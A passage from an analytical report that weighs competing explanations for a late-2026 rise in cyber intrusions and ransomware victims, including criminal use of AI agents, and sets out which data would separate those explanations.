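Nord's other reasons are more convincing. The founder of a group called The Gentlemen seems to have led a crew of Qilin affiliates before falling out over money, and lured former colleagues away by letting them keep 90% of each ransom. The Gentlemen and Qilin have competed for victims ever since. Both have carried out attacks that only steal data, which is quicker than encrypting it. Nord found that groups still got in through the same weaknesses as before, mainly stolen passwords, missing login checks and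 unpatched software.

These explanations suggest that the two rises had different causes. Free agents are probably the largest single cause of the October surge in break-ins, with the PHP flaws and extra reporting as smaller causes. Most of the growth in named ransomware victims came before that surge, and competition between gangs may explain it at least as well as AI does.

### How the three views fared

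RUSI forecast in August 2026 that AI would not much change the number of ransomware victims, because criminals already had more targets than they could handle. The forecast has held up well so far. Check Point counted 1,042 named victims in August, and Data Breaches Digest counted 1,085 in October and 1,076 in November. These monthly totals differ by less than the trackers' counts for the same quarter do. The "too busy" reply also fits RUSI's reasoning. But three months is a short test, and victims who paid quickly would not appear in these counts.

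RUSI also thought that ransomware groups were unlikely to use agents widely while their existing methods were profitable. Most of the Artex campaigns that companies have described involve stolen logins, cryptocurrency, banks or espionage, and the descriptions include little about established ransomware groups. The forecast may be right about ransomware but leave out the larger change, which seems to be happening in other kinds of intrusion. The operation that ran on stolen computing power also suggests that AI can reduce some of the running costs that the business argument relies on.

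Hilt and McArdle predicted that criminals would experiment with agents for a while and then adopt them very quickly. The spread of Artex from nothing to more than 1,600 live consoles in about three months fits this pattern. Their proposed cause fits less well, because ransomware was still profitable. Median payments among Coveware's clients were higher in the third quarter than in the second, and new groups kept appearing. Also, no leading gang had shown that agents made it rich. A free tool that was easy to use seems to have been enough, perhaps because it made agents easier to try.

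It is too early to call this a nexus event. Artex is easy for a hacker to start using, so many of the consoles may belong to people who will give up after a few weeks, as the buyers of "Dark AI" chatbots did. There is no good evidence so far that criminals are earning their living from agents.

According to the gradual view, crime rises a little each time attacks get cheaper. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 describes "a year-long climb in volume", and NCC Group's figures rose over the summer, as this view predicts. October's jump was bigger than gradual growth would suggest, but a free tool that does hours of skilled work also cuts the cost of an attack more than usual. The extra incidents Rapid7 recorded were mostly minor, as we would expect if cheap agents were making more attempts with little chance of a large payoff.

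The same view predicts more attacks on small companies, but the evidence for this is weaker. Huntress, which mainly protects small and medium-sized businesses, saw no increase. Its customers may be unusually well defended, but Huntress should have been among the first to notice if agents were making small companies worth attacking in large numbers.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Payments per incident would be the most useful figure. If incidents in the last quarter of 2026 prove much higher than before while total payments stay flat, as they did in 2025, that would support the view that collecting money is the bottleneck. Longer waits for a reply among victims who had agreed to pay would strengthen that evidence. If payments rose in step with incidents, most gangs must have had spare capacity. If the extra income went mainly to groups that used agents, and their rivals then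 copied them, that would be Hilt and McArdle's nexus event.

Response firms could test the gradual view by checking whether the typical victim had fewer employees after August, since they know the size of each client. They should leave out companies that only found a failed attempt, because agents try so many targets that these companies would outnumber the actual victims.

The mix of crimes matters because extortion, AI account theft, cryptocurrency theft and espionage are limited by different things. If most of October's extra cases were stolen logins, a flat count of ransomware victims would be unsurprising, because extortion might rise only after someone bought and used those logins. A lasting rise in extortion a few months later would then count against RUSI's forecast.

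Security companies should publish incidents per thousand customers, because a company that signs up 30% more customers will probably see about 30% more incidents. They should also give the date and method of the first break-in in each incident. A rise that began in September would suggest Artex as the cause, while one that began after 21 October and mostly involved PHP would suggest the new flaws.
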